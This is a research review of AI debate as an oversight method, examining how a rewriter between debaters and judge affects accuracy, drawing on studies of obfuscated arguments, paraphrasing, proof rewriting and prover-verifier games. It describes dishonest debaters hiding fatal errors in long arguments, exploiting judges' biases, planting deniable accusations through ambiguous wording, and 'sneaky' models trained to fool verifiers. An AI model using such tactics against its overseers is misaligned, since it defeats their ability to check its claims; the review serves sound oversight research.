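Dishonest debaters could also learn to write arguments whose content becomes more convincing when restated. For example, a rewriter that tends to replace unfamiliar arguments with familiar ones might turn a subtly invalid argument into the valid one it resembles.

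### Long wrong arguments

In the model, the wrong side has a simple argument, but wrong arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that nobody can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, so the honest one can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

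In their recipe, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend. It picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that this claim is true and supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater either has something true to defend or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

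*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example using prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into intervals, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but he would have to factor x to say which.

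A rewriter that damages long arguments could help the judge when the wrong argument is longer than the correct one. With p = 0.95, a one-step correct argument and a ten-step wrong one, the model gives an accuracy of 0.86, slightly better than with no garbling. There are reasons to doubt that this would happen often.

Obfuscated arguments are hard to refute but may be easy to restate. "x has no factor between these two numbers" is a simple sentence, and a weak rewriter can copy it out for as many intervals as Alice chooses. Barnes and Christiano's method for constructing these arguments uses claims that sound like ones an honest debater would make, so the arguments don't need the unfamiliar ideas that a rewriter has trouble with.

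Even when the rewriter garbles a step, the wrong argument may not get weaker. The debater making it needs each step to look plausible, so a false step may work just as well after the rewriter turns it into a different plausible falsehood. The error helps the honest debater only if it leaves a gap or contradiction that someone can point out, and the judge holds that flaw against the debater whose argument it is.

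Honest arguments can also be long. In one comparison, Barnes and Christiano set out two honest arguments that had around 30 claims each with less than half of the structure filled in. They found that it is very hard for the judge to distinguish the honest case from the dishonest one. The remaining difference is that every step in the honest argument is correct when checked, compared with almost every step in the dishonest one.

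Garbling removes this difference. If an honest argument has 100 steps and the rewriter has a 99% chance of getting each one right, the rewritten version contains one error on average, and has at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The dishonest opponent's complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere is now probably true. Barnes and Christiano also found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. A 1% garbling rate alone would account for all the doubt that this threshold allows.

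Rewriting is more likely to help when the deception depends on wording. UK AISI describes an argument that seems valid only because a term changes meaning between subclaims. A rewriter that understood the subject could expose the trick by giving the two meanings different names, but one that didn't might use a single term throughout and make the argument look tidier.

### Prover-estimator debate

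Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. At the end, the judge decides a single small subclaim directly. Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

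Suppose one of q subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is most likely true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 1/q². Alice therefore gets very little reward for an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims at once. An honest Alice is guaranteed a way to win only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects this definition, after an error in the original had undermined the main theorem.) For example, ρ is 4 for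 a majority vote with two thirds in favour, and n for a chain of n steps that all have to hold. Catching wrong arguments doesn't require stability, so the method errs on the side of rejecting unstable arguments, even correct ones.

This definition applies to garbling. If the rewriter reverses each subclaim with probability at most 1 − p, then the conclusion of a ρ-stable argument changes with probability at most ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.95, that probability is at most 20% for the majority vote and at most 50% for a chain of ten steps. Unlike the earlier model, the bound doesn't assume that errors are independent. The bound also suggests that a rewriter would do less additional harm in prover-estimator debate than in ordinary debate, because the rules already discourage the arguments that the rewriter is most likely to ruin.

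The judge also has much less to do. Alice and Bob can exchange subclaims and probabilities without the judge reading any of them, so a rewriter between them and the judge would have to restate only the last subclaim. The rewriter would have less content to garble, but removing rhetoric would also help less because there would be less of it.

However, much then depends on that last subclaim. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a successor to prover-estimator debate, Bob picks a subclaim at random in each round, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, his chance of catching a wrong answer is at least 1 in 4³ = 64 per run, so overseers have to repeat the debate many times. Alice never loses a run if she is honest, so a single loss shows that she is dishonest.

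A rewriter that reversed the last subclaim in 1% of runs would break this rule. Over 64 runs, an honest Alice would lose at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The overseers would have to count losses instead, and distinguish an honest debater who loses 1% of runs from a dishonest one who may lose as few as 2.5%. They could do this, but only with many more debates. Each additional round also divides Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a lie by four, while the rewriter's error rate stays the same.

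## Experiments that vary the rewriter or the difficulty of the text

The most direct experiment would have a weak model and a strong one rewrite the same debates, then compare the judge's verdicts. No published study appears to do this. The evidence on how much a rewriter's ability matters comes from other kinds of text, including mathematics problems, patient records, scientific papers and models' own written reasoning. The next section covers experiments in which researchers rewrote proofs before grading them, which is closer to debate.

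The closest debate experiment varied the style of the arguments but did not compare rewriters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. They largely fixed each side's arguments and evidence, then had the model write one side's speeches again in a style meant to exploit a cognitive bias. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

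A perfect rewriter might recover those 8.6 points in a debate where only the wrong side used such tricks, but that figure is probably too high because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already shifted at least one of six model judges. A faithful rewriter would also preserve much of the manipulation. The wordy version contained an extra supporting reason, another version contained logical fallacies, and a third changed where information appeared. Jargon is the clearest example of a change in wording alone, and its estimated effect of 7.2 points was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Speaking order had a larger effect than any of these, and neutral wording does not remove it. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

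### Replacing one rewriter with another

*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites well-known mathematics problems so that models can't answer them from memory. A model changes each problem's numbers, wording and setting but keeps its mathematical structure. For instance, a question about the cost per page of two notebooks became one about four sketchbooks. The same model then rejects any rewrite that is ambiguous or impossible. Other models translate the rewritten problem into Lean and look for a proof of the answer, and Lean checks the proof. A rewrite succeeds only if it passes every stage.

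Zhou and colleagues then changed only the model that does the rewriting and screening. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Qwen3-MAX succeeded on 88.31% of problems, Qwen3-32B on 68.55% and Qwen3-8B on 58.87%. The smallest model failed about three and a half times as often as the strongest.

The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model produces more usable rewrites, even of easy material, but it doesn't measure how much content a weaker one loses. The rewriter had to invent new numbers that give a sensible answer, which a debate rewriter never has to do, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that it garbled the text. A faithful rewrite can also count as a failure because the proof search failed. With Qwen3-MAX as the rewriter, allowing three proof attempts per problem instead of one raised success from 76.21% to 88.31%. An unfaithful rewrite can succeed, because the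 later stages compare the rewritten problem with its Lean version but never with the original, so a rewrite that turned one sound problem into a different sound problem would pass.

In one failed proof, a weak model changed content that it only had to copy. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was given a statement to prove, which said that a landlord who collects $350 a month from each of four tenants and pays $1,100 a month in costs makes an annual profit of $3,600. When the model wrote the statement out again, it gave the annual profit as 3,600 / 12, or $300, which is the monthly figure. Such errors were rare, since stray formatting tokens caused more than 94% of this model's failures. Lean could reject the result here, but a judge in a policy debate would read the wrong number.

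*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures lost content more directly. One model reads a long document and a question, then writes a short text. A second model must answer the question from that text alone. This is much like debaters' arguments passing through a rewriter to a judge. On questions about synthetic patient records, the second model was 1.6 times as accurate when the first was a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters rather than 1.5 billion, and the larger model's texts were less than a quarter as long.

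He and colleagues found that improving the second model, the reader, helped much less. Enlarging it from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by no more than 12% on the patient records and 1% on company filings. A strong judge is therefore unlikely to make up for a weak rewriter that leaves out a fact the judge cannot learn any other way.

Larger condensing models also did better on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. Among the condensed texts with errors, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out a detail the answer required. These are shares of the errors from all model sizes combined, so they don't show how often a weak model makes errors when restating science.

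A small rewriter may also lose less than these results suggest, because a condensing model has to leave out most of the document, while a debate rewriter is supposed to keep everything. But it could lose more, because following an unfamiliar argument is harder than finding a fact in a patient record. GPT-4o answered 4 percentage points more questions correctly from condensed texts written by models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than from the full patient records, so a weaker model can help a stronger reader, at least when the original is long and most of it is irrelevant.

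Measuring a rewriter's errors on scientific text is difficult. NSPDI's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026), from a research group at the University of Virginia, describes training two smaller Llama models on Claude Opus 4.6's summaries of papers in computer science, physics and mathematics. Several widely used automatic scores were higher for summaries that copied the source paper word for word than for summaries that brought its findings together better. A debate rewriter chosen by such a score might copy the argument, including its rhetoric.

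### Making the text harder

Zhou and colleagues also used MATH, a set of problems ranging from basic high-school exercises to olympiad level. With Qwen3-MAX as the rewriter, success fell steeply as the problems got harder.

| Difficulty level | Rewrites that passed every check |
|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 92.2% |
| 2 | 75.8% |
| 3 | 73.9% |
| 4 | 57.1% |
| 5 (hardest) | 33.7% |

Qwen3-MAX did best at every level, but Zhou and colleagues show the two smaller models' results by level only in a plot, so it is hard to tell whether the gap between rewriters grows on harder problems. The decline may be due more to the prover than to the rewriter, because harder problems need harder proofs. On 30 problems from a 2025 competition, the system produced no successful rewrites.

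Zhou and colleagues tested three older rewriting methods for comparison, and these are more informative because they have no proof stage to filter out errors. For two of them, the share of rewritten problems with a correct answer attached fell from around 90% at levels 1 and 2 to between 75% and 80% at levels 4 and 5. For all three, the share that were clearly stated and the share that were solvable both stayed between 89% and 100%, with no clear decline as the problems got harder. Some of the errors may be in the new answer rather than the rewritten problem. Even so, checking whether a rewritten argument reads well would probably miss most of the errors.

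Text can also be hard to understand when its ideas are simple. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, studied garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misread at first. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" makes many readers think that the man hunted the deer, which isn't stated. The models had to paraphrase both this sentence and a plain version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", as two short sentences, one about the man hunting and one about the deer running.

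Almost every model got more than 90% of the plain sentences right, and every model did worse on the garden-path ones. Among these, the models did best when the wrong reading was implausible, for example when a child rather than a deer ran into the woods. This looks like substitution on a small scale, since a model is most likely to report the wrong event when that event is familiar. Amouyal and colleagues also asked the models whether the man hunted the deer. The more probability a model gave to the correct answer, the more likely it was to paraphrase the sentence correctly, although the relationship was moderate.

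The sentences in each pair state the same facts in nearly the same words, so the experiment isolates the effect of a misreading better than most. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The difficulty is also grammatical, and a debater who wanted the rewriter to understand could remove it by adding a comma.

A dishonest debater could deliberately leave out the comma after "investigated" in "While the regulator investigated the company destroyed its files". The sentence doesn't specify whom the regulator was investigating. If the rewriter's version states that the regulator investigated the company, the judge reads an accusation that the debater never made, and the debater can truthfully deny having lied.

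### Paraphrases that lose doubt

A rewriter can keep every step of an argument and still change how certain it sounds. One experiment on reasoning models suggests that this matters. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, often with remarks like "wait" or "let me check". In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) stopped nine models partway through problems that all nine could solve. In one condition, Qwen-2.5-32B paraphrased everything a model had written so far, with instructions to preserve all the information and the order of the steps. The original model then continued from the paraphrase.

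About 15% of sentences in the models' normal reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and about 8% in what the models wrote next. Accuracy remained high, but paraphrasing lowered it more consistently than any of the six other changes von Recum and colleagues tried, including inserting false mathematical statements and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Three of the nine models also produced reasoning about 60% shorter, which suggests that they checked their work less, while two others wrote far more than usual.

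The loss of doubt may not explain all of the loss of accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by adding the word "Wait" after the paraphrase on logic problems. The share of problems that a model usually got right rose by 3 percentage points when the paraphrase came early in the reasoning, but by only 0.2 points when it came near the end. "Wait" also helped after several of the other changes, so it may simply prompt a model to recheck its reasoning.

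A debate judge does not continue the debater's reasoning, so it may not be harmed in the same way. But a rewriter applying a neutral house style may also remove wording that matters. If an honest debater writes that one step is less certain than the rest, the judge can check that step more closely. The rewriter might treat this caveat as a verbal habit and cut it. The rewritten argument would then claim more than the debater did, and the opponent could attack it for overconfidence.

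Checking whether a paraphrase preserves the original's content may not reveal that it expresses less doubt. Von Recum and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare 100 paraphrases from each subject with the originals. It judged 98% equivalent in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic, even though the paraphrases had dropped much of the doubt. They attribute the higher figure for science to its more formulaic reasoning; paraphrases of mathematics and logic sometimes lost subtle points.

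These are among the few available estimates of how often a whole piece of reasoning survives a rewrite. All three are above the roughly 84% that the correct argument needed for rewriting to break even in the illustrative model. But the conditions were favourable. Even the smallest of the nine models, with 1.5 billion parameters, could solve every problem, so the paraphrasing model was unlikely to misread the reasoning. The experiment also used only one paraphrasing model, so it can't show how the rate changes with the paraphraser's ability.

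### When the writer and reader have trained together

A rewriter's suitability depends on more than its ability. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in rounds. The model writes a summary at the end of each round and starts the next with only the question and that summary. They then replaced its summaries with ones written by Qwen3-4B, a larger model. The table gives accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

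| | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, own summaries | 29.48% | 27.92% | 71.64% |
| Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's summaries | 32.40% | 28.75% | 73.75% |
| After reinforcement learning, own summaries | 50.94% | 35.83% | 85.86% |
| After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's summaries | 48.42% | 33.63% | 84.62% |

The larger model's summaries helped at first, probably because the small model had learned to summarise by imitating examples that Qwen3-4B had written. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the small model for reaching correct answers, and its own summaries became more useful to it than the larger model's. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write summaries that suited its own later reasoning.

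The differences are small. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, the drop in score after training is less than one problem, though each figure is an average over 32 attempts. The experiment also provides little evidence about weak rewriters, because the replacement was the larger model and a summary is supposed to leave things out.

It does suggest a risk for debate. If a debater and a model judge train together without a rewriter, the debater may learn to write in ways that help this particular judge decide correctly. Adding a rewriter afterwards could then lower accuracy, even if the rewriter understands every argument. Including the rewriter from the start of training would be safer, because the debaters and the judge could adapt to it.

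### How much the reader can repair

A good rewriter might make an argument easier to use. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) took written reasoning from four models and produced a concise and a wordy version of each piece. Each model rewrote its own reasoning in one condition, and Qwen3-32B did all the rewriting in the other. The original model then read a version with the numbers hidden and gave an answer. Wang and Reid measured how much more accurate the answers were after the wordy version than after the concise one.

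The effect of wordiness often depended on which model did the rewriting. In 18 of 52 comparisons, wordiness helped with one rewriter but had no effect or did harm with the other, and in 14 of those 18 the effect was larger with Qwen3-32B's rewrites. OLMo-2-7B, a small model from a different family, gained 4.1 percentage points on grade-school problems from Qwen3-32B's wordier text but only 0.6 points from its own.

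However, Qwen3-32B's wordy versions were typically 17% to 45% longer than the models' own, which might account for some of the difference. Length is unlikely to explain all of it. In a separate test, Wang and Reid padded concise reasoning with fluent but empty text, and accuracy barely changed for most models. Real reasoning of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded text. They did not compare Qwen3-32B's versions with the models' own at equal length.

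This suggests that a capable rewriter could help a weak judge in a debate by spelling out steps. It doesn't show how often a weak rewriter makes mistakes, because Wang and Reid filtered out rewrites that failed an equivalence check. When a model did the checking, it accepted wordy rewrites more readily than concise ones, while a checker based on the structure of the calculation did the opposite. An overseer who relied on either checker could end up favouring one style for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

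Wang and Reid also replaced a correct step in the reasoning with a false one. This lowered accuracy on grade-school problems by 5 to 20 points. On yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, models given the corrupted reasoning scored 9 to 34 points lower than models given no reasoning.

The reasoning models in the study by von Recum and colleagues handled false steps far better than Wang and Reid's models did. They often wrote "wait", rejected the error and went on to the right answer. But they had already solved the same problems and could think before answering, while Wang and Reid's models had to answer immediately. A debate judge may have time to think, but will rarely have solved the problem already.

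## Experiments that translate solutions before checking them

Researchers who use models to grade mathematical proofs have begun to rewrite the proofs first, because a clearer text is easier to judge. This differs from debate because the rewrites are meant to fix unclear structure rather than rhetoric, and there is no opposing debater. The experiments are still informative because the proofs are difficult, experts have marked the errors in them, and the researchers compare grading with and without the rewrite.

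### How Pseudo-Formalization works

Lean can check a proof because every statement has a single meaning and every step's dependencies are explicit. But its libraries don't yet cover much of modern research mathematics, and translating a research proof into Lean can take months. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the proof in ordinary language. A model called the translator divides the proof into modules, each with premises, an argument and a conclusion. If an argument uses another module's conclusion, the translator must name that module, and modules can't depend on each other in a circle.

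The translator is told to keep the original wording where possible and not to fix anything. A step that lacks justification in the original must still lack it in the rewrite.

The same model then compares the rewrite with the original in a faithfulness check. It looks for claims that have become stronger or weaker, missing or added arguments, changed notation, misread reasoning and misplaced assumptions. If it finds any, the translator tries again with a list of the discrepancies. For competition problems, the translator gets three attempts in total, after which the process continues even if the check still finds faults.

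In the next step, Block Verification, the model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. In one solution to a 2024 olympiad problem, an early lemma proves that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later step concludes from this that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since {1, −2} also satisfies the lemma. The rewrite put the lemma next to the argument that misused it, which helped the model catch the error.

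In the last stage, calibration, the model reads the original solution, the rewrite and the list of suspected errors, and decides which errors are real. Barkallah and colleagues warn the model in its instructions that the rewrite may have introduced some of the suspected errors. They run the whole process up to eight times on each competition solution and reject a step if any run rejects it.

### Results

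Barkallah and colleagues mainly compared Pseudo-Formalization with direct judging, in which the same model reads the original solution and marks each step right or wrong. They used a test set from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) of 200 model-written solutions to 80 competition problems, with all 1,860 steps labelled by mathematicians. With eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly rejected 28% fewer steps per solution.

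A harder test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Pseudo-Formalization found more of these known errors than the other method and raised fewer objections that didn't match one. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

The most demanding test used proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems unpublished research problems and expert referees review the answers. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 seriously flawed and 3 correct, with 24 errors in all. In a single run, Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were genuine. Direct judging found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections were genuine.

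With only 24 errors, that difference is about three more errors found. The improvement is probably real, since the results all point the same way. But these results mostly measure how well a method finds mistakes. A debate rewriter also has to keep correct arguments intact, and three correct research proofs are too few to test that.

### Was the translator weaker than the writers?

The model that translated the competition solutions was probably about as capable as the models that wrote them, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a large capability gap. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions in 2025, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small but newer model, translated them. Pandit and colleagues had already tested its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, at judging the steps. GPT-5 mini's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong steps, was 81%, compared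 with 87% for GPT-5, 83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.4 mini outperforms GPT-5 mini on all the science, coding and reasoning tests in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*.

The research proofs are more informative. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the four systems that wrote them. Three relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and the fourth used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system because its proofs had so many errors, so at least two of the remaining three used GPT-5.5 Pro. The translator was the ordinary GPT-5.5 at its high setting.

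In preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit, GPT-5.5, which did the translating, solved none of the ten problems, and neither did several other models. The four systems together produced acceptable proofs for seven. The rewrite still helped, even though the translator had failed to find the arguments itself. This is encouraging for debate, although the gap between the translator and the four systems was modest. Reading a proof is easier than discovering one, and the model that checked the modules could look up definitions and cited theorems on the web.

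Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the AI proofs often covered routine parts in great detail but treated the most difficult steps briefly, sometimes claiming that a key step followed from "standard arguments". This would make a rewriter's job harder in a debate, because it might fill such a gap with its own argument or cut the sentence as empty. For these proofs, Barkallah and colleagues tell the translator to write "None" where the original gives no argument. They also have the whole rewrite checked for damage, such as "almost every" becoming "every" or a generic name replacing an unusual one. Replacing the name is a small substitution, like describing a new code as a version of an old one.

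Barkallah and colleagues also compared three sizes of GPT-5.4 on 35 of the research papers. OpenAI reports that the full model scores 93.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while mini scores 88.0% and nano 82.8%. Pseudo-Formalization beat direct judging with all three, so even a fairly weak model can write translations that help its own judging. But because each model carried out every stage, the comparison can't show whether errors came from translation or from checking. For debate, it would be useful to know what happens when nano translates and the full model judges.

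### Removing one stage at a time

Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and repeated the test on the competition solutions.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No faithfulness check | Slightly worse than the full method, better than direct judging, about a quarter cheaper |
| No separate module checks; one call reads the original and the rewrite | Worse than the full method, better than direct judging |
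| No final decision on which suspected errors are real | Worse than direct judging |
| No rewrite; a separate call judges each original step, with the whole solution in view | Fewer false objections, but many more missed errors |

The faithfulness check made surprisingly little difference. The translations may have been mostly faithful already, since the translator was about as capable as the writers. The same model also ran the check, so it may have repeated its own misreadings, or calibration may have caught the resulting errors later. A rewriter much weaker than the writers could need the check more and be worse at performing it.

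The version without a final decision is the closest to debate with a rewriter. A model still matched the objections to the original steps, but it had to accept every objection, so the verdict depended on how the checker interpreted the rewritten text. This version did worse than not rewriting the solution. Some of the loss may not be due to garbling, because the missing calibration step also discards petty objections and finds errors that the module checks missed. Still, rewriting helped when a model could go back to the original before deciding, and a debate judge would have only the rewritten version.

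Splitting up the work doesn't explain the benefit either. The version with no rewrite made about as many calls per solution as the full method, but needed six runs to find as many errors as direct judging found in one. Stating the premises and conclusions explicitly seems to matter. That is also the part that requires understanding the proof. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that "producing a faithful Pseudo-Formal rewrite is not trivial".

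### Prover-verifier games

An older approach trains the strong model itself to write for a weaker reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a strong model called the prover solves grade-school mathematics problems, and a weaker model called the verifier estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover is rewarded in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in another for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats. This training aims to improve legibility, which is how easily a weaker reader can follow and use a stronger model's reasoning.

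The method had some success. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the solutions also became easier for people to check when they had little time. But the prover got only about 60% of the problems right, while a model trained just to be correct got 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax. Debaters would lose accuracy in a similar way if they gave up a true answer because a weak rewriter couldn't convey its defence.

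### A separate translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's job between two models. They train a solver to get the right answer, freeze it, and then train a translator to restate its solution in a form the verifier can check. This design is the closest in this section to a purpose-built debate rewriter.

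The translator also has two roles. As the faithful translator, it writes a text z that should reach the same answer as the solver. As the sneaky translator, it knows the correct answer and writes a text z′ that argues convincingly for a wrong one. The verifier gives each text a score v between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Let c be 1 if a text's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if its final answer matches the solver's. Averaged over problems, the rewards are:

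verifier's reward = −½ [ℓ(v(z), c(z)) + ℓ(v(z′), c(z′))]

translator's reward = ½ [r(v(z), f(z)) + r(v(z′), 1 − c(z′))]

The penalty ℓ is zero only when the verifier's score equals c. The function r is always higher for a text that fulfils its role than for one that doesn't, and among texts that do, it increases with the score.

Kim and Lee prove a theorem about this game when the verifier commits to its strategy first. A set of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own, exactly when three conditions hold:

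- The faithful translator always gives the solver's answer.
- The verifier fully accepts every faithful translation whose answer is correct.
- The verifier fully rejects every possible text whose answer is wrong.

An unfaithful translator could earn more by switching to the solver's answer. If a wrong text could win any credit from the verifier, the sneaky translator would use it, and the verifier would lose reward that a perfect verifier would keep.

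The theorem covers every possible wrong text, but real training only exposes the verifier to the ones the sneaky translator finds. Kim and Lee therefore approximate the equilibrium in rounds. They trained the solver and the translator from Llama-2-7B-chat, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. They used 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other two models, with 16 solver solutions for each problem.

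The translator writes four versions of a solution, and Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores so that the four average zero. A version earns −2 if it fails its role or if its score is at or below average. For a version that scores above average, the sneaky translator earns the rescaled score. The faithful translator earns that score if the solver was right and loses the same amount if the solver was wrong.

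The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which means it gave a different answer on about two problems. The legibility tax almost disappeared. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single prover could not reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee think this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. In the second round, the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions, a sign that the verifier had become harder to fool.

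For debate, the main weakness is the definition of faithfulness. A translation counts as faithful if the final answer matches, even if the argument is lost or changed. "Allowing for the size of the stones, A is the better treatment" would pass, even though it omits the kidney-stone argument. So would a completely different argument that reached the same answer. A debate rewriter always knows which answer each side is defending, so it could score 100% on this measure while garbling everything else. The translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, which could mean better writing or some loss of nuance. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

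The experiment also had no capability gap between solver and translator, because both came from the same model, which is old by current standards. The faithful translator's reward depends on whether the solver was right, so training a rewriter this way would encourage it to present arguments more convincingly when it judges them correct. A rewriter weaker than the debaters may well judge the simpler argument correct, and presenting it more convincingly would add to the advantage that argument already has.

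### Translating proofs into Lean

Translation into Lean is a stricter test, because a computer checks the result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) had seven models translate proofs of 744 mathematics problems. Two other models first paraphrased each problem and proof, both freely and as numbered steps, which gave five versions including the original. A translation counted as fully correct if Lean accepted it and a judging model found that the statement and proof both kept the original meaning.

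Paraphrasing the proofs changed how often models translated them correctly, sometimes by a lot. On miniF2F, a set of 244 competition and course problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B translated 1.2% of the originals correctly and 12.7% of one set of free paraphrases. ProofBridge, a model trained for this kind of translation, fell from 21.3% on the originals to as low as 17.6% on paraphrases. It did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the originals but worse on all four kinds of paraphrase.

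Much of the smaller variation was chance. ProofBridge's results differed in correctness 18.4% of the time when it translated the same text twice, and 20.1% of the time when it translated two different versions of a proof. DeepSeek's change is too large to dismiss as chance, but no style was best for every model. A debate's house style would therefore have to suit its judge, and neutral wording alone wouldn't guarantee that.

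The second half of the study is more relevant to garbling. Gui and colleagues changed one number or symbol in a proof, or deleted the reasoning for one step, and checked whether the translation kept the change. For example, a proof might go from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16 instead of 14. A faithful translation keeps the 16, so Lean can detect the error. Most translations restored the original. When Gui and colleagues changed a step in one proof to "rewrite 4 as 5²", ProofBridge wrote 2².

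This table shows how often models kept a changed number in a proof. It leaves out translations in which neither number appeared.

| Model | miniF2F | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| ProofBridge (trained from Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B) | 39.4% | 41.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| ProofFlow (uses Goedel-Prover-V2-8B as one component) | 32.6% | 24.4% |

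This is direct evidence of substitution, in which a model that knows a proof's usual form may write that form even when the text it was given differs. Greater ability didn't prevent this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the most correct translations overall but was among the least faithful to these edits.

The problem is probably less severe in debate. Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that compiles, which encouraged the models to correct errors, and they suggest that instructions or training aimed at preserving errors might help. The math problems are also well known, so a model could have remembered the original numbers. A debate rewriter told to copy every figure should do much better, but any repair it made would hide the flaw that the opponent wants to point out.

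### What a debate rewriter could borrow

A house style could require modules. The most vulnerable part of the kidney-stone argument would then look like this:

> Premises: Doctors knew the size of the stones before they chose a treatment. They used A for most of the large stones. Large stones are harder to clear with either treatment.
>
> Conclusion: The overall success rates make A look worse than it is.

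The condition about what the doctors knew now has its own place, so it looks less like background, and an auditor would be more likely to notice if the rewrite dropped it. ProofFlow, which maps how the steps of a proof depend on each other before translating them, provides some support for this approach. It kept changed numbers far more often than its Goedel component did alone.

The rewriter still has to recognise the condition as a premise, and it may not if the argument is too difficult for it to follow. Modules also repeat statements, because one module's conclusion becomes another's premise. If the rewriter words the same statement differently in each module, it can break a valid argument.

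Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs in modules from the start, which should be much easier than finding the proofs. In a debate, each debater could divide up its argument the same way and leave the rewriter to restate one short piece at a time. The division, which is the hardest part of the job, would then fall to a strong model that nobody has to trust, since the opponent can attack a misleading division. But a dishonest debater could choose divisions that hide a weak step, and someone would have to settle the dispute. If settling it requires understanding the whole argument, the overseers again need a model that is both strong and trusted.

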